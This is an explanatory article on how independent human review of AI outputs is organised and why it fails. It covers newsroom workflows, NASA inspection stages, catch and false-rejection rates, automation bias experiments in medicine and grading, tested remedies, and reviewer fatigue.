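# Independent human review of AI outputs: how it is designed and where it breaks down

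## How independent review of AI output is organised

In independent human review, someone who did not produce an AI system's output examines it before anyone relies on it. The producer may be a person, a company or the AI system itself. Hospitals, newspapers, software teams and, since 2026, committees of mathematicians all do some version of this. To count as independent, the reviewer must also be free of pressure from the producer and form their own judgement. Both of these conditions are harder to meet than finding a reviewer who did not produce the output.

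*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how journalists review AI output at two newspapers. VG, Norway's largest newspaper, publishes roughly 200 new articles a day, and an AI model proposes a headline, search terms and other details for each. A second model checks each proposal before any journalist sees it. Across all the newsrooms using the system, this model rejected about one proposal in six in October 2026. A journalist then checks the proposal, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Bergens Tidende, a regional daily with the same owner, publishes 15 to 20 stories of its own a day. Its reporters write the stories, and the AI writes only a short version of each finished one. The reporter checks this version, then an editor does.

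The newspaper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes a few seconds to a couple of minutes, and that about one short version in ten needs a fix. Nobody had measured either figure. Trattner discloses that VG's owner and Bergens Tidende help fund the research centre he directs.

That reporter is only partly independent as a reviewer. The reporter did not write the summary and knows the story better than anyone, so checking takes less time than the three to five minutes needed to write a summary by hand. But the reporter reads the AI summary before deciding what a good one would contain, and has no distance from the story, so is badly placed to notice if the summary repeats a wrong date from it. The editor has more distance but knows that the reporter has already approved the summary, and both work for the company that chose the tool.

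The phrase "human in the loop" covers several different jobs. A user checks their own AI-assisted work, as when a VG journalist asks one of the newspaper's AI "buddies" for a better headline and judges the reply. According to VG's account of the tool, published by OpenAI, a journalist reviews every suggestion before use. An operator approves or blocks an action a machine is about to take, such as an AI agent deleting a file, often with seconds to decide and no finished product to examine. An independent reviewer examines existing work that they had no part in making.

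*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer, where people and AI do the work, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work, assess the risk, decide and intervene. One person can have a role in both layers. A radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool and overrides its mistakes is both a user and an overseer, while a senior radiologist who audits those readings afterwards is only an overseer.

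### The stages of a review

Software engineers worked out a detailed procedure for review long before they had AI output to check. NASA's *Software Formal Inspections Standard* (2013) divides an inspection into planning, an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework and follow-up. Reviews of AI output involve much the same decisions, in roughly this order:

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
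|---|---|---|
| Selecting outputs | Everything the AI system produced | The outputs a person will examine; the rest go out unexamined or wait |
| Assigning reviewers | The selected outputs and a pool of reviewers | One or more named reviewers for each output |
| Deciding what reviewers see | The output, its sources, the machine's reasons, earlier opinions | A fixed package for each reviewer |
| Recording judgements | The package | A written verdict with reasons, one per reviewer |
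| Settling disagreements | Conflicting verdicts | One decision, with the original verdicts intact |
| Releasing or rejecting | The decision | A released output, or one that goes back for repair |
| Keeping a record | Verdicts, corrections, time spent | A file from which an outsider can judge the review |

VG selects every output for review, but an institution with more output than reviewers needs a filter, which is often another model. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) describes an audit in which a language model set aside lower-priority pages, a more thorough AI pass wrote structured notes on the rest, and a person had to judge each case before anyone made a public claim about a page or an insurer. The human check protects insurers from false accusations, but it cannot catch a fault on a page that the first filter set aside. If a filter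 passes on eight in ten faulty pages and reviewers spot nine in ten of those, the whole process finds 72% of the faulty pages.

NASA instead screens out bad work before inspection. The moderator, who runs the inspection, looks over the product quickly and sends it back to its author if it fails the entry criteria, for example if it has a major defect on every page. VG's second model similarly screens out bad work before a person reviews it.

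Assignment rules usually require fewer reviewers when the reviewers are more experienced. Fourteen reviewers screened candidate tasks for *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a project that curates test tasks for AI agents. Each task needed one review by a senior reviewer or at least two by junior reviewers, and a reviewer could accept it, flag it for repair, reject it or escalate it. NASA wants at least three inspectors and recommends no more than six. The author takes part but may not moderate, and may not act as the "reader" who paraphrases the product for the group, because authors tend to read out what they meant instead of what they wrote. NASA also advises against putting managers on the team, since inspectors may keep quiet about defects if they fear that a manager will hold the defects against the author.

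What reviewers see matters as much as who they are. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), two physicians independently reviewed 161 requirements that were high-risk, uncertain or in dispute. A third physician, who could see the earlier opinions, then reviewed 61 escalated requirements. The study calls this step an escalation review and does not count it as blinded agreement among three raters. The third physician was not blinded, since blinding means hiding from a reviewer what another reviewer or the machine concluded. This is a reasonable way to reach a decision, but the third opinion is weak evidence that the first two were right.

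A package can also mislead reviewers by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. One early assessment reported an apparent error in a formula about failure probabilities because the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped an overbar, the mark that changes "succeeds" to "fails". The objection was correct for the garbled formula but not for the one in the manuscript, and the revised assessment withdrew it.

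The timing of reviewers' verdicts and the categories available to them both matter. NASA's inspectors send their lists of possible defects to the moderator at least one working day before the group meets, so each has looked alone before hearing the others. Sienicki and Sienicki sort findings into confirmed errors, unresolved gaps, omissions that a reader could fill in, and "verification incomplete", for checking that did not go deep enough to support a verdict. If a form offers only "pass" and "fail", a reviewer who runs out of time will probably tick "pass".

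Arbitration is the procedure that settles a disagreement between reviewers. For *KathaTrace* (2026), a project on AI-generated visual stories, three reviewers independently judged the same 5,000 records. They agreed unanimously on 4,101, and the other 899, or 18%, went to arbitration. The project stored each reviewer's decision separately from the final label, so the disagreements can still be studied. Averaging the decisions would have erased them, a point Sienicki and Sienicki make about one of the OpenAI proofs. One reviewer of that proof asked for minor revision, while another asked for major revision because key analytic steps were too compressed to check, and a score halfway between the two would describe neither opinion.

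Someone must be responsible for deciding when an output can be released. Under NASA's rules, the author must correct every major defect. The moderator then verifies the corrections, checks whether they introduced new defects, and returns the product if it still falls short. Less formal settings often don't assign this responsibility. *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen* ("The newsroom must own the workflow, not just the test") is by Lillegjære and Vold (2026), who edit Fjell-Ljom, a small Norwegian newspaper that has tried AI on hundreds of cases. When asked to summarise the minutes of a meeting, which contained no quotations, their model several times added some. They found that errors arose when the task was unclear, the model lacked context, or nobody had decided when a person must check the work. At Fjell-Ljom, a person now makes the final decision on any task that requires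 journalistic judgement or where a mistake would have serious consequences.

The record should include reviewers' effort because, according to NASA's software engineering handbook, inspectors who spent very little time or skipped individual preparation are very unlikely to have found most of the defects. Such records can also show how little time each item received. The three KathaTrace reviewers finished in 17 days, averaging almost 300 records each per day. In a workshop exercise described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI grader's marks on 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

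### Verification and validation

A reviewer has to compare an output with some reference, and the choice of reference determines which errors the reviewer can see. NASA's *IV&V Overview* (IV&V stands for independent verification and validation) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification checks whether the output meets its specification ("Are we building the product right?"), while validation checks whether the specification serves the people who will use the result ("Are we building the right product?").

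Suppose the specification for a news summary requires it to be short and to contain only information from the story. A summary can meet both conditions, and so pass verification, but fail validation because it leaves out the main point, a common complaint at Bergens Tidende. The reporter notices the omission because they know the story's purpose, but a checker who had only the specification would approve the summary.

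The gap between verification and validation is clearest in computer-checked mathematics. A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. The computer can determine whether the proof establishes the statement in the file, but not whether that statement means the same as the theorem in the published paper. Sienicki and Sienicki add a second comparison, between the published theorem and the achievement claimed in the announcement, which depends on earlier literature, originality and credit. Machines can now do a great deal of the verification in this field, so validation makes up a larger share of human reviewers' work.

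### Catch rate, miss rate and false rejection

The catch rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, and the miss rate is the share they don't. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct outputs they reject. Neither the catch rate nor the false-rejection rate means much alone. For example, a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless, so a test that scores only the errors found rewards reviewers for rejecting too much. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the checking of AI work as signal detection, a framework that measures how well a reviewer tells good work from bad separately from how readily they reject it.

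Most institutions track the error rate after review rather than the catch rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that reviewers find and correct. The error rate after review can be low even when reviewers catch nothing. Suppose two desks each handle 1,000 AI summaries a month. At the first desk, 20 summaries are faulty and the reviewer approves everything unread. At the second, 200 are faulty and the reviewer finds and corrects 180. Each desk publishes 20 faulty summaries, an error rate of 2%, although the catch rate is zero at the first and 90% at the second. If a share *p* of outputs is faulty before review and the catch rate is *c*, the share still faulty afterwards is *p*(1 − *c*). A good model and a good reviewer both lower this figure, so it does not show on its own whether the review works. If the first desk's model gets worse and produces 200 faulty summaries the following month,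 all 200 will be published.

The share of outputs that a checker rejects is no better a measure. That share is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*, where *f* is the false-rejection rate. VG's second model rejects about one attempt in six, but a program that rejected one in six at random would produce the same figure. The estimate at Bergens Tidende that one summary in ten needs a fix has a similar weakness, because it counts only the faults that somebody noticed. The catch rate is 100% if one summary in ten is faulty, but 50% if two in ten are. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way. That is reassuring, but the newspaper would know of such a mistake only if someone had spotted it later.

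Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, and one way to know is to plant them. In each of its collections, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used 45 copies of scientific papers with planted errors to measure catches and 15 clean copies to measure false alarms. The reviewers in that study were AI systems, but the design works equally well for people. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this kind of test with a checklist. An auditor using a checklist can confirm that the overseer has been trained and that a stop button exists, but still not know whether the overseer would notice a wrong output. Testing costs far more, however, and a result from one setting may not apply in another.

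Few newsrooms seem to be checking their AI output. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* cites a survey of 448 newsrooms in which the most common measure of success with AI was efficiency, with 42% reporting time saved.

### Three senses of independence

A reviewer is independent of the machine's answer if they would have reached the same verdict without seeing it. The strictest way to ensure this is judgement-first review, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's answer. Reviewers who see the answer first may show automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking for oneself. This can lead to commission errors, in which the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it.

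Adding reviewers does not guarantee that they are independent of one another. A second reader who knows the first reader's verdict may repeat it. Two readers who never speak may still make a common-cause error, where both miss the same mistake because, for example, they trained in the same place or worked from the same faulty source. Reviewers who share responsibility may also each do less because they assume the other will catch what they miss, which psychologists call social loafing.

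The producer can weaken a review without changing any individual verdict, by choosing what the reviewer examines, setting the deadline, paying the fee or overruling the result. NASA's programme for independent verification and validation guards against the first by letting the reviewing organisation choose which parts it examines. Faas and colleagues draw on earlier work to list four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. Pressure from a producer threatens the first and last of these. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people have the responsibility but not the power. A legal duty to appoint an overseer does not by itself remove that illusion.

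A reviewer can be independent of the project that produced a result without being independent of AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point to two other mathematical papers, one that partly confirms an OpenAI result and one that complements a different one. Neither paper's authors took part in OpenAI's project, but both papers disclose help from AI models, including OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol.

Distance from the work also has a drawback, because the people furthest from it tend to know least about it. Trattner compares the quick checks at Bergens Tidende with a Workday survey of 3,200 employees who use AI at large companies, in which rework took up nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. The survey relies on self-reports and the comparison is loose, but his explanation is plausible: an office worker who receives someone else's AI-written document must first find out what a right answer would look like, which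 the reporter already knows.

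## Automation bias: when reviewers follow the machine

Psychologists studied automation bias in cockpits long before people began checking the output of language models. The classic experiment appears in *Does automation bias decision-making?* by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999). Participants did a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without it did better on the monitoring task. Those who had it made omission errors, missing events that the computer failed to announce. They also made commission errors, following its recommendations even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were always accurate.

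Commission and omission errors call for different defences. A reviewer can test a wrong recommendation, but nothing prompts them to look for a problem the machine missed. A journalist at VG, for example, could easily treat a headline as sound because the newspaper's second AI model had not flagged it. Most recent experiments measure how many people accept planted wrong answers, so researchers know more about commission errors than omission errors. Some cases involve both, as when an AI labels a diseased heart "normal", which is a wrong recommendation and also gives the doctor a reason to stop looking.

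### Why reviewers follow

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the older research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained the problem mainly in terms of attention. People monitor an automated system worst when other tasks compete for their attention. Experts were as prone to this as novices, it affected teams as well as individuals, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevented it. Most people who check AI output at work have other tasks too, and tiredness and the rarity of errors make checking harder.

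Reviewers may also follow the machine to save effort, which experimenters can easily test by changing how much work it takes to reject an answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse gas emissions figures each, supposedly extracted from company reports by an AI. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make. About half the workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type corrections rejected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones.

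The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting takes effort. That is accurate, but the workers who had to type also rejected fewer *correct* figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra effort seems to have made people less willing to reject any figure, but no worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. That still matters where missing an error does more harm than an unnecessary second look. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person judge an answer and another correct it.

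How often workers caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the typing. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the task's rules. Some apparent deference to the machine may therefore be ignorance of the rules. The experiment can't separate the two because it had no group working without AI suggestions.

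The third proposed cause is trust. People come to trust a machine that is usually right, and they keep trusting it when it is wrong. Beck and colleagues tested this by making the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, which had no detectable effect on how workers treated the next seven. Three examples may be too few to change anyone's mind. Workers' existing views of AI did predict their performance. Among the roughly 1,230 who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, sceptics rejected more correct figures but caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. Researchers can't randomly assign scepticism, so other differences between the groups could explain this.

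Trust in the AI seemed to build up over a longer task. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), students diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether dark or light cells predominated in an image. An AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images, and was always wrong on the ten that had one particular mix of cells. Students told nothing about the AI's accuracy followed it more often on the later of those ten images than on the earlier ones. Yet they estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time, not far from the true 17%, so they knew roughly how often it failed but not when.

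### How often the machine misleads reviewers

In an early and much-cited study of automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that accuracy fell sharply on those 12, even among very experienced readers. It adds that the experiment measured reactions to a simulated product, so the figures don't carry over directly to hospitals.

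Comparing people who received wrong advice with people who received none isolates the harm better than comparing the same readers under wrong and right advice, because right advice presumably helped them. Vicente and Matute included an unassisted group in their third experiment, which had 243 participants. That group misclassified 4% of the images on which the AI was programmed to fail, while people who used the AI without a warning misclassified 35%.

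The most reassuring figures come from a 2023 crossover study in the medical-informatics journal *JAMIA*, in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee scans, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. According to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*, the AI raised accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

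"Almost half" is a share of a small number of mistakes. In 8,000 readings with AI, clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one 132 times, and replaced a wrong diagnosis with the AI's correct one 833 times. Clinicians using the AI diagnosed knees better than either did alone, but they were less good at catching the AI's errors. In the roughly 9% of readings where the AI was wrong, clinicians were right about 77% of the time when working alone but 67% with its answer on the screen.

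These results, rounded, show how people judged the cases on which the machine was wrong:

| Task | Correct in the comparison condition | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 80% (same readers, right advice) | 20% |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 82% (same readers, right advice) | 46% |
| Cell images, no warning | 96% (other people, no AI) | 65% |
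| Knee scans | 77% (same clinicians and scans, no AI) | 67% |

Several things could explain why the knee clinicians were less affected by the AI's errors. Their screen showed how much confidence each AI diagnosis deserved, based on the system's record on earlier scans. Before starting, they saw examples of the AI being wrong and were told not to rely on it completely. Their figures may also overstate the harm, since people who read a scan twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason. When the AI was wrong, clinicians changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in 1.7% of all readings, but they also changed a wrong diagnosis to a right one in 0.8%. They were poor judges of their own susceptibility, though, and all 20 whom the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

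Experience reduces automation bias, but it is unclear by how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI gave false alarms, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63%. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that very experienced readers can avoid the bias, and the very experienced mammogram readers were clearly affected by it.

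All these systems had a fixed error rate. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a good system deteriorates. Its 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The paper calls them all physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. It was then right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

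Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. While the AI was working well, the participants did worse than the AI alone. Once it deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than people working unaided. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards that they had noticed the decline, rising to 18 when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed.

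Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, which allowed a comparison with unaided work. Their first answers remained about equally accurate throughout, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants took the growing disagreement as a sign that they themselves were getting worse, and suspect that the advertised 96% contributed.

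### When reviewers discount the machine

Reviewers can also rely too little on AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer can therefore neglect the evidence because the AI is confident and still make too little use of its prediction.

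Whether a reviewer defers can also depend on the direction of the error. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, others that an AI had. The mark was either too harsh, for work that deserved 8, or too lenient, for work that deserved 2. A list beside the exercise showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the fair mark.

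Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they believed that an AI had given it. Their own marks were off by 1.58 points on average, compared with 1.38 when they believed it came from a colleague. That is a raw difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 0.30 points, or 22%. The label made no statistically significant difference for the lenient mark, so a general trust or distrust of machines does not explain the results.

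The explanation is less certain. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers leave a strict AI's marks alone because it seems competent and responsible. But teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions, and they gave those ratings only after choosing a mark. Even when the harsh mark was attributed to a colleague, teachers left almost half of the three-point error uncorrected. Much of what is called automation bias may therefore come from seeing another answer first, whether it came from a person or a machine.

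### Testing the remedies

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a 2026 survey of earlier reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommended remedies for automation bias without assessing whether the remedies worked. Two of the reviews recommended keeping a human in the loop, although automation bias affects the human in that role.

Warnings are the easiest remedy to implement. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, students who were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were incorrect misclassified 13% of the images that the AI got wrong. The figure was 20% for students told that the AI was 80% correct, and 29% for those told nothing. This suggests that stating the error rate works better than stating the success rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes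 reduced errors on such images from about 30% to 17%.

The third experiment used the same general warning, which barely reduced errors while people had the AI's help. People who received the warning misclassified 32% of the images on which the AI failed, compared with 35% for those who used the AI without a warning and 4% for those with no AI. Vicente and Matute report a more lasting benefit. After the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group made its characteristic mistakes at a rate of 15%, compared with 24% in the unwarned group and 6% among people who had never had AI help. This evidence is also weak, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. Only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who had never had help.

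Most participants in both AI groups said they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations, so the problem was hardly that they didn't know it could be wrong. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers on the grading experiment, makes a similar point in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*: "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". The team is now developing training to show teachers how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong.

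The newsletter AI-Rx concludes that training does not prevent automation bias, based on *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025. According to the newsletter, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, which covered how language models work and how to spot their errors. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. The newsletter reports that the physicians anchored on the AI's confident recommendations despite their training.

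That conclusion is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate". But all the physicians had taken the course, and the trial compared those who received faulty advice with those who received sound advice. It can therefore show that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but not whether they are less vulnerable than untrained ones, which is what a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to pay for such a course.

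Beck and colleagues offered half of the workers in their experiment a bonus of £0.75, on top of a £1.95 fee, for finishing among the most accurate 10%, but this did not improve accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. The workers may also have been trying hard already and not known enough to do better, which would fit their poor results on errors that required an understanding of the rules. How online workers respond to a small prize is a poor guide to how a radiologist or an auditor would respond to pay.

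Many regulators and developers favor explanations as a remedy, expecting that reviewers who see the machine's reasons can spot the bad ones. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 572 clinicians in 13 American states, each of whom read nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute breathing problems. Systematically biased AI models lowered the clinicians' accuracy. Explanations based on the patients' images did not reverse this effect, according to a summary of JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023).

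Vicente and Matute describe the wider research on explanations as mixed, with some studies finding that explanations increase over-reliance. They also cite a meta-analysis in which explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. An explanation can help a reviewer who checks it against the evidence, but it may only make the answer look better supported to a reviewer in a hurry.

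The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, reminding users that they were responsible for the final decision did not help, but giving them separate ratings of each candidate on several factors, instead of one overall score, did. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's follow-up to their flight experiment, participants held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors of both kinds. They expected to justify how well they had done, which is more demanding than a reminder that the decision is theirs. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of AI-based hiring, found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output, so accountability probably helps only if it makes people verify more.

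A more radical remedy is to hide the machine's answer where it is likely to mislead. The knee study identified the range of AI outputs that did more harm than good, and estimated that withholding them would reduce automation bias by 42%. This figure was calculated rather than measured in a trial, and it assumed that clinicians would revert to the diagnoses they had made without AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a simulation study from 2026, found that withholding predictions helped when the human was better than the machine, but that showing all of them was preferable when the machine was better. An institution would therefore need to know whether its reviewers or its machine performed better before deciding to withhold predictions.

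### Judgement-first review

Of those remedies, only withholding keeps the reviewer from seeing the machine's answer before forming an opinion. Judgement-first review also does this, by asking for the reviewer's own decision first. Its best-known support comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021). *To trust or to think* tested three designs meant to force people to think, using lay participants who made decisions about food. Participants either made their own decision before the AI's recommendation appeared, had to wait for the recommendation, or saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the recommendation and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so reviewers may not put up with them in practice.

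The heart-sound study found no such benefit. On the last ten recordings, where every AI answer was wrong, participants who had committed to a judgement first got 52% of their final answers right, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite when they registered the study. This result doesn't establish that judgement-first review does harm, because each group had 24 people, individual results varied widely, and the gap amounts to little more than one recording in ten. The mismatched visual traces also make the results for those ten recordings hard to interpret. But the study should still have revealed a large protective effect if there was one.

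Part of the difference may lie in what each study compared. Buçinca and colleagues measured their three designs against screens that included explanations, which can themselves encourage over-reliance. Schlicker and colleagues tested one design against a bare recommendation of "normal" or "abnormal", so there may have been less over-reliance to reduce.

The participants' confidence in their own judgement is probably more important. Nearly half of the people in the heart-sound study reported no professional experience, and on average they rated their ability to interpret heart sounds at 3 out of 5. They had also just read that the AI was 96% accurate. Someone in that position who disagrees with the machine can reasonably change their answer. Recording a judgement first ensures that the reviewer has an opinion, but gives them no reason to defend it. Most people know more about food than a medical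 student knows about heart murmurs, so the lay participants may have had firmer opinions to start with.

How reviewers can settle a disagreement with the AI also matters. Participants in the heart-sound study could replay the recording as often as they liked, but they had no patient to examine and no other test results to consult. A reporter who disagrees with an AI summary can go back to the story and find the relevant sentence. Judgement-first review should work better when reviewers who disagree with the AI can check fresh evidence than when they can only weigh one impression against another. No experiment has yet compared the two situations directly.

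Even when reviewers keep their first verdict, the machine's answer can affect how sure they are of it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked trainee radiologists why they revised their first reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. They changed the category for mixed reasons, sometimes because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own initial judgement.

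In the heart-sound study, participants' first answers stayed about as accurate as ever, but their revised answers became less accurate. This suggests that an institution should store the first answer and not let the reviewer overwrite it. Someone else could then settle the disagreements. The stored answers would also help detect when a system has started to fail, a task that Schlicker and colleagues would rather give to hospitals and developers than to busy physicians. If reviewers working alone are right on 75% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the machine's, they will disagree with a 90% accurate machine on 30% of cases. If the machine's accuracy drops to 50%, they will disagree on half. A hospital that logged first answers could see that increase even if, as in the experiment, hardly any of its doctors noticed that something was wrong.

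## Fatigue, volume, rare errors and loss of skill

Reviewers who never defer to a machine can still miss its errors. Their attention may fade during a long sitting, and after dozens of correct items they may approve the next one out of habit. When errors are rare, even a fresh reviewer tends to stop looking too soon. Over months, people who work alongside an AI system may also lose some of the skill they need to check it. These problems need different remedies, since a break may revive a tired reviewer but will not restore a lost skill.

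### Attention within a shift

People detect fewer rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. British researchers recorded it in the Second World War among radar operators, who detected fewer submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then reproduced it in the laboratory. Royal Air Force observers watched a pointer jump round a clock-like dial for two hours and had to report the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far as usual. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended shifts of no more than 30 minutes for such work.

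In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) describe rules that came from research on the vigilance decrement, such as breaks every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners. The medical database Medline lists 608 studies of the decrement, but they found only four earlier ones from real workplaces.

A trial in England's breast screening programme tested the effect on a large scale. Two readers in the programme examine every woman's mammograms, in batches. If both read a batch in the same order, they will be most tired for the same women. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) describes the trial, called CO-OPS, in which software randomly assigned each batch to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. With opposite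 orders, a cancer that came late in the batch for one reader would come early for the other. The trial covered 1,194,147 women, 46 screening centres and 360 readers.

Reversing the order made no difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 0.02 percentage points to a gain of 0.04. That excludes the gain the researchers had expected from earlier records, which was 0.05 points, or one extra cancer per 2,000 women. If one reader had been alert on cases where the other was tired, the two should also have disagreed more often when they worked in opposite orders, but they did not.

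Some features of the trial could have hidden a real effect. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, though the result was the same in the 16 centres whose software concealed it. About 13% of the readings in the opposite-order group did not follow the assigned procedure, which would slightly reduce any measured benefit. The batches were also short. A typical batch of 35 women took roughly 20 to 40 minutes to read, and the performance of Mackworth's observers began to decline only after 30 minutes.

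In 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed the data to test longer sittings, joining consecutive batches into sessions that ended only when a reader paused for 20 minutes. They also counted cancers that came to light within three years of a clear result, which let them estimate the share of cancers that readers caught. That share did not fall measurably over 200 women, which took most readers more than two hours. Readers also raised fewer false alarms as sessions went on, with the share of women recalled for further tests falling from 4.7% to 3.2%. The average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

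Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers became more reluctant to recall anyone as a session went on, and that the women they stopped recalling rarely had cancer. The same reluctance could do more harm elsewhere. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but the number of cancers detected fell by 5%. An office whose reviewers reject fewer AI outputs in the afternoon therefore can't tell from that alone whether they have become more accurate or more lenient.

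The laboratory findings are probably a better guide to watching an AI agent's actions scroll past than to checking a document that the reviewer can reread. Mackworth's observers had to catch a double jump that was over in an instant, while a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it. The observers also could not set the pace or take a break when they wanted one, and nobody's health depended on their answers. Pace seems to matter in real work too. In a study of 22 airport screeners, signs of a vigilance decrement appeared mainly when bags came through quickly.

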